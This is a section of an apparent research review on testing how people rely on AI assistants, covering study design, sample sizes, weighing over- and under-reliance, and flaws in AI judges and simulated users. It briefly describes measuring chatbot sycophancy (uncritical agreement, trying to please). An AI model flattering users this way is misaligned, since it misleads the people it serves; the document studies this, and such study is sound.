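The researchers also have to check that the introductions worked. They can ask participants "How did the assistant arrive at that reply?" or "Out of ten bad plans, how many would it have approved?" It is best to ask these questions at the end or put them to a separate group, because taking part in a test can change what people believe. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2026), 254 people looked for faults in a chatbot. On average, they considered it more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found any.

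If an introduction convinces only some of its readers, the researchers should still compare everyone assigned to each introduction. People who accept the description of the assistant as a companion may have been lonelier to begin with, so comparing only those people with the other groups would lose the benefit of random assignment.

For questions with a right answer, participants should answer alone, read the assistant's reply and then give a final answer, with some money at stake. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether someone followed the assistant or already agreed with it. They should also record what participants do between the two answers, such as redoing a sum. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that final outcomes alone can't show whether someone had good reason to rely on an answer or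 simply complied.

Personal questions often have no right answer, but researchers can still check that the two versions of a reply differ as intended. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed an eight-item questionnaire with 877 people in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. It scores a chatbot for uncritical agreement, trying to please and excitement. The raters read other people's conversations, so their scores show how a reply looks to an observer, not how it affects the person who receives it.

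The effects of advice can take time to appear. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends taking measurements immediately for factual tasks but days or weeks later for advice. Researchers could follow up by asking whether people resigned, reviewed their budget or spoke to their sister, and by repeating some of the wellbeing questions used in the month-long trials.

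Researchers can't ethically give people who take antidepressants bad advice about stopping. They can use invented cases to test replies that might do harm, but when people are making real decisions, they can compare only replies that experts consider acceptable. Researchers will therefore never directly test the most dangerous combinations of reply, belief and circumstances, and developers will have to rely on clinicians' judgement for those.

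### How many people it needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs about

people per group = 15.7 / *d*²

The table applies this to effects from studies described earlier.

| Effect | *d* | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| More errors in cover letters after learning how the assistant works | 0.67 | 35 |
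| Feeling that one has already talked a matter through enough | 0.26 | 230 |
| Expecting it to take more effort to be understood | 0.18 | 480 |
| Less loneliness after two weeks without AI | 0.10 | 1,570 |

The cover-letter study had 24 people per group, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. A study that small probably overestimates any effect it detects. Jones and colleagues kept 123 people in their first experiment, or about 40 per group. They found that an assistant that had always been right changed people's confidence 14 points more than one that had been right half the time. The difference between the half-right assistant and one that had always been wrong was 11 points, which could have been due to chance.

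Effects on behaviour may be small too. People who saw the machine video followed 57% of contradictory answers, while the others followed about 64%. Detecting that difference would take about 760 people per group if each judged one answer. If each judged four, the number could fall as low as 190, but it would be higher if people tend to treat all four alike.

The fuller test must also show that the safer version helps some groups more than others. Comparing two differences takes about four times as many people in total as detecting a single difference of the same size. For an effect of 0.26, the total rises from about 460 to 1,860. If the groups differ by only half as much, it rises to about 7,400. Showing each person both ordinary and safer replies would reduce these numbers, because each person then provides part of the comparison.

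Tests that follow people over time cost more because they must recruit extra participants to allow for dropouts. The year-long study of Character.AI users retained 439 of its 1,182 participants. At that rate, a test that needs 1,000 people at the end must start with about 2,700.

### Weighing the two kinds of error

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and distinguishes reliance from appropriate reliance, which is telling right advice from wrong advice and acting on the difference. A test therefore has to count over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

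Suppose two groups get different introductions to the assistant and then see the same 200 answers, of which 140 are right and 60 are wrong.

| | Framing A | Framing B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 126 | 112 |
| Right answers rejected | 14 | 28 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 42 | 30 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 18 | 30 |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong answers accepted) | 70% | 50% |
| Under-reliance (share of right answers rejected) | 10% | 20% |
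| Total errors | 56 | 58 |

A leads to slightly fewer errors than B, 56 against 58. But if accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, B is safer, because the total harm is 3 × 42 + 14 = 140 under A and 3 × 30 + 28 = 118 under B. B is safer whenever accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.2 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

That conclusion depends on how often the assistant is wrong, which the researchers chose. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that got 190 of the 200 answers right, A would lead to 7 wrong acceptances and 19 wrong rejections, and B to 5 and 38. With wrong acceptances still counted as three times as bad as wrong rejections, the totals are 40 for A and 53 for B, so A is now safer. B would be safer only if accepting a wrong answer were more than 9.5 times as bad as rejecting a right one. A developer should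 recalculate the result using the real assistant's accuracy before acting on it. Running the test at close to the real assistant's accuracy is better still, because people might behave differently with a more accurate assistant.

How bad each error is also depends on the user. Accepting a wrong answer about savings might be twice as bad as rejecting a right one for someone with a well-paid partner, and 20 times as bad for someone with debts and a child. With the more accurate assistant, A would be safer for the first person and B for the second.

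Because developers can't choose what users believe, they should work out the downsides of both the ordinary reply and the safer one for each group of users, and look at the worst result as well as the average. It helps to decide before the test how much harm would be too much, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.

### How tests mislead

AI judges are cheap, but they may apply a built-in definition of safety instead of the one they are given. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges new definitions of what counts as unsafe. On one set of prompts, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed over 15%. They were more than twice as likely to adapt to the new definitions when the researchers replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2". A judge told to assess replies for a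 reader who trusts the assistant like a calculator might similarly go on judging for a typical reader. Developers can check for this by including cases where the reader's belief about the assistant should change the verdict and having people score a sample. People can disagree too. When a second parent rated some of the CAREBench replies, the two parents agreed 78% of the time.

Simulated users are language models that play the part of people. Wang and Hu compared several of them with published results from human participants. In one version of the test, the best model differed from people's reliance rates by an average of 22.5 points. Its estimates of how reliance varied between topics were off by 8.3 points, whereas repeating the study with new people should give an error of about 3.5. Assuming that the topic made no difference would have given an error of 4.6. The models were fairly old,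 and newer ones may do better.

Two other comparisons with real people suggest that the problem is more general. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative and too positive, which made the AI agents look more successful than they were. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users matched real users least well when the real users spoke African American or Indian English. Simulations can still help find obvious faults before a study with people.

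How much people say they trust an assistant is an unreliable guide to how much they rely on it, so a test needs to observe what they do. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI fact-checking, trust explained about 18% of the variation in how far people followed the AI's advice. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI but relied on it heavily.

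A single exchange can't show whether people learn from experience. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence that the assistant was wrong. Without feedback, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. A test that reveals the right answer after each question may therefore make an assistant look safer than it would be for questions about careers or relationships, where nobody reveals the answer. Records of real conversations cover longer periods. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that these records show what users say next but largely miss what users believe and later decide.

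An average score can hide low scores for the people most at risk. GPT-5's financial advice scored 5.8, 4.9 and 3.2 for users with low, medium and high vulnerability, which averages 4.6, between "moderately safe" and "safe". The choice of participants can also hide these risks. Jones and colleagues recruited psychology undergraduates for their first experiment, and a reply that is safe for them may not be safe for a 70-year-old who lives alone. A developer who expects such users should recruit enough of them to report their results separately.
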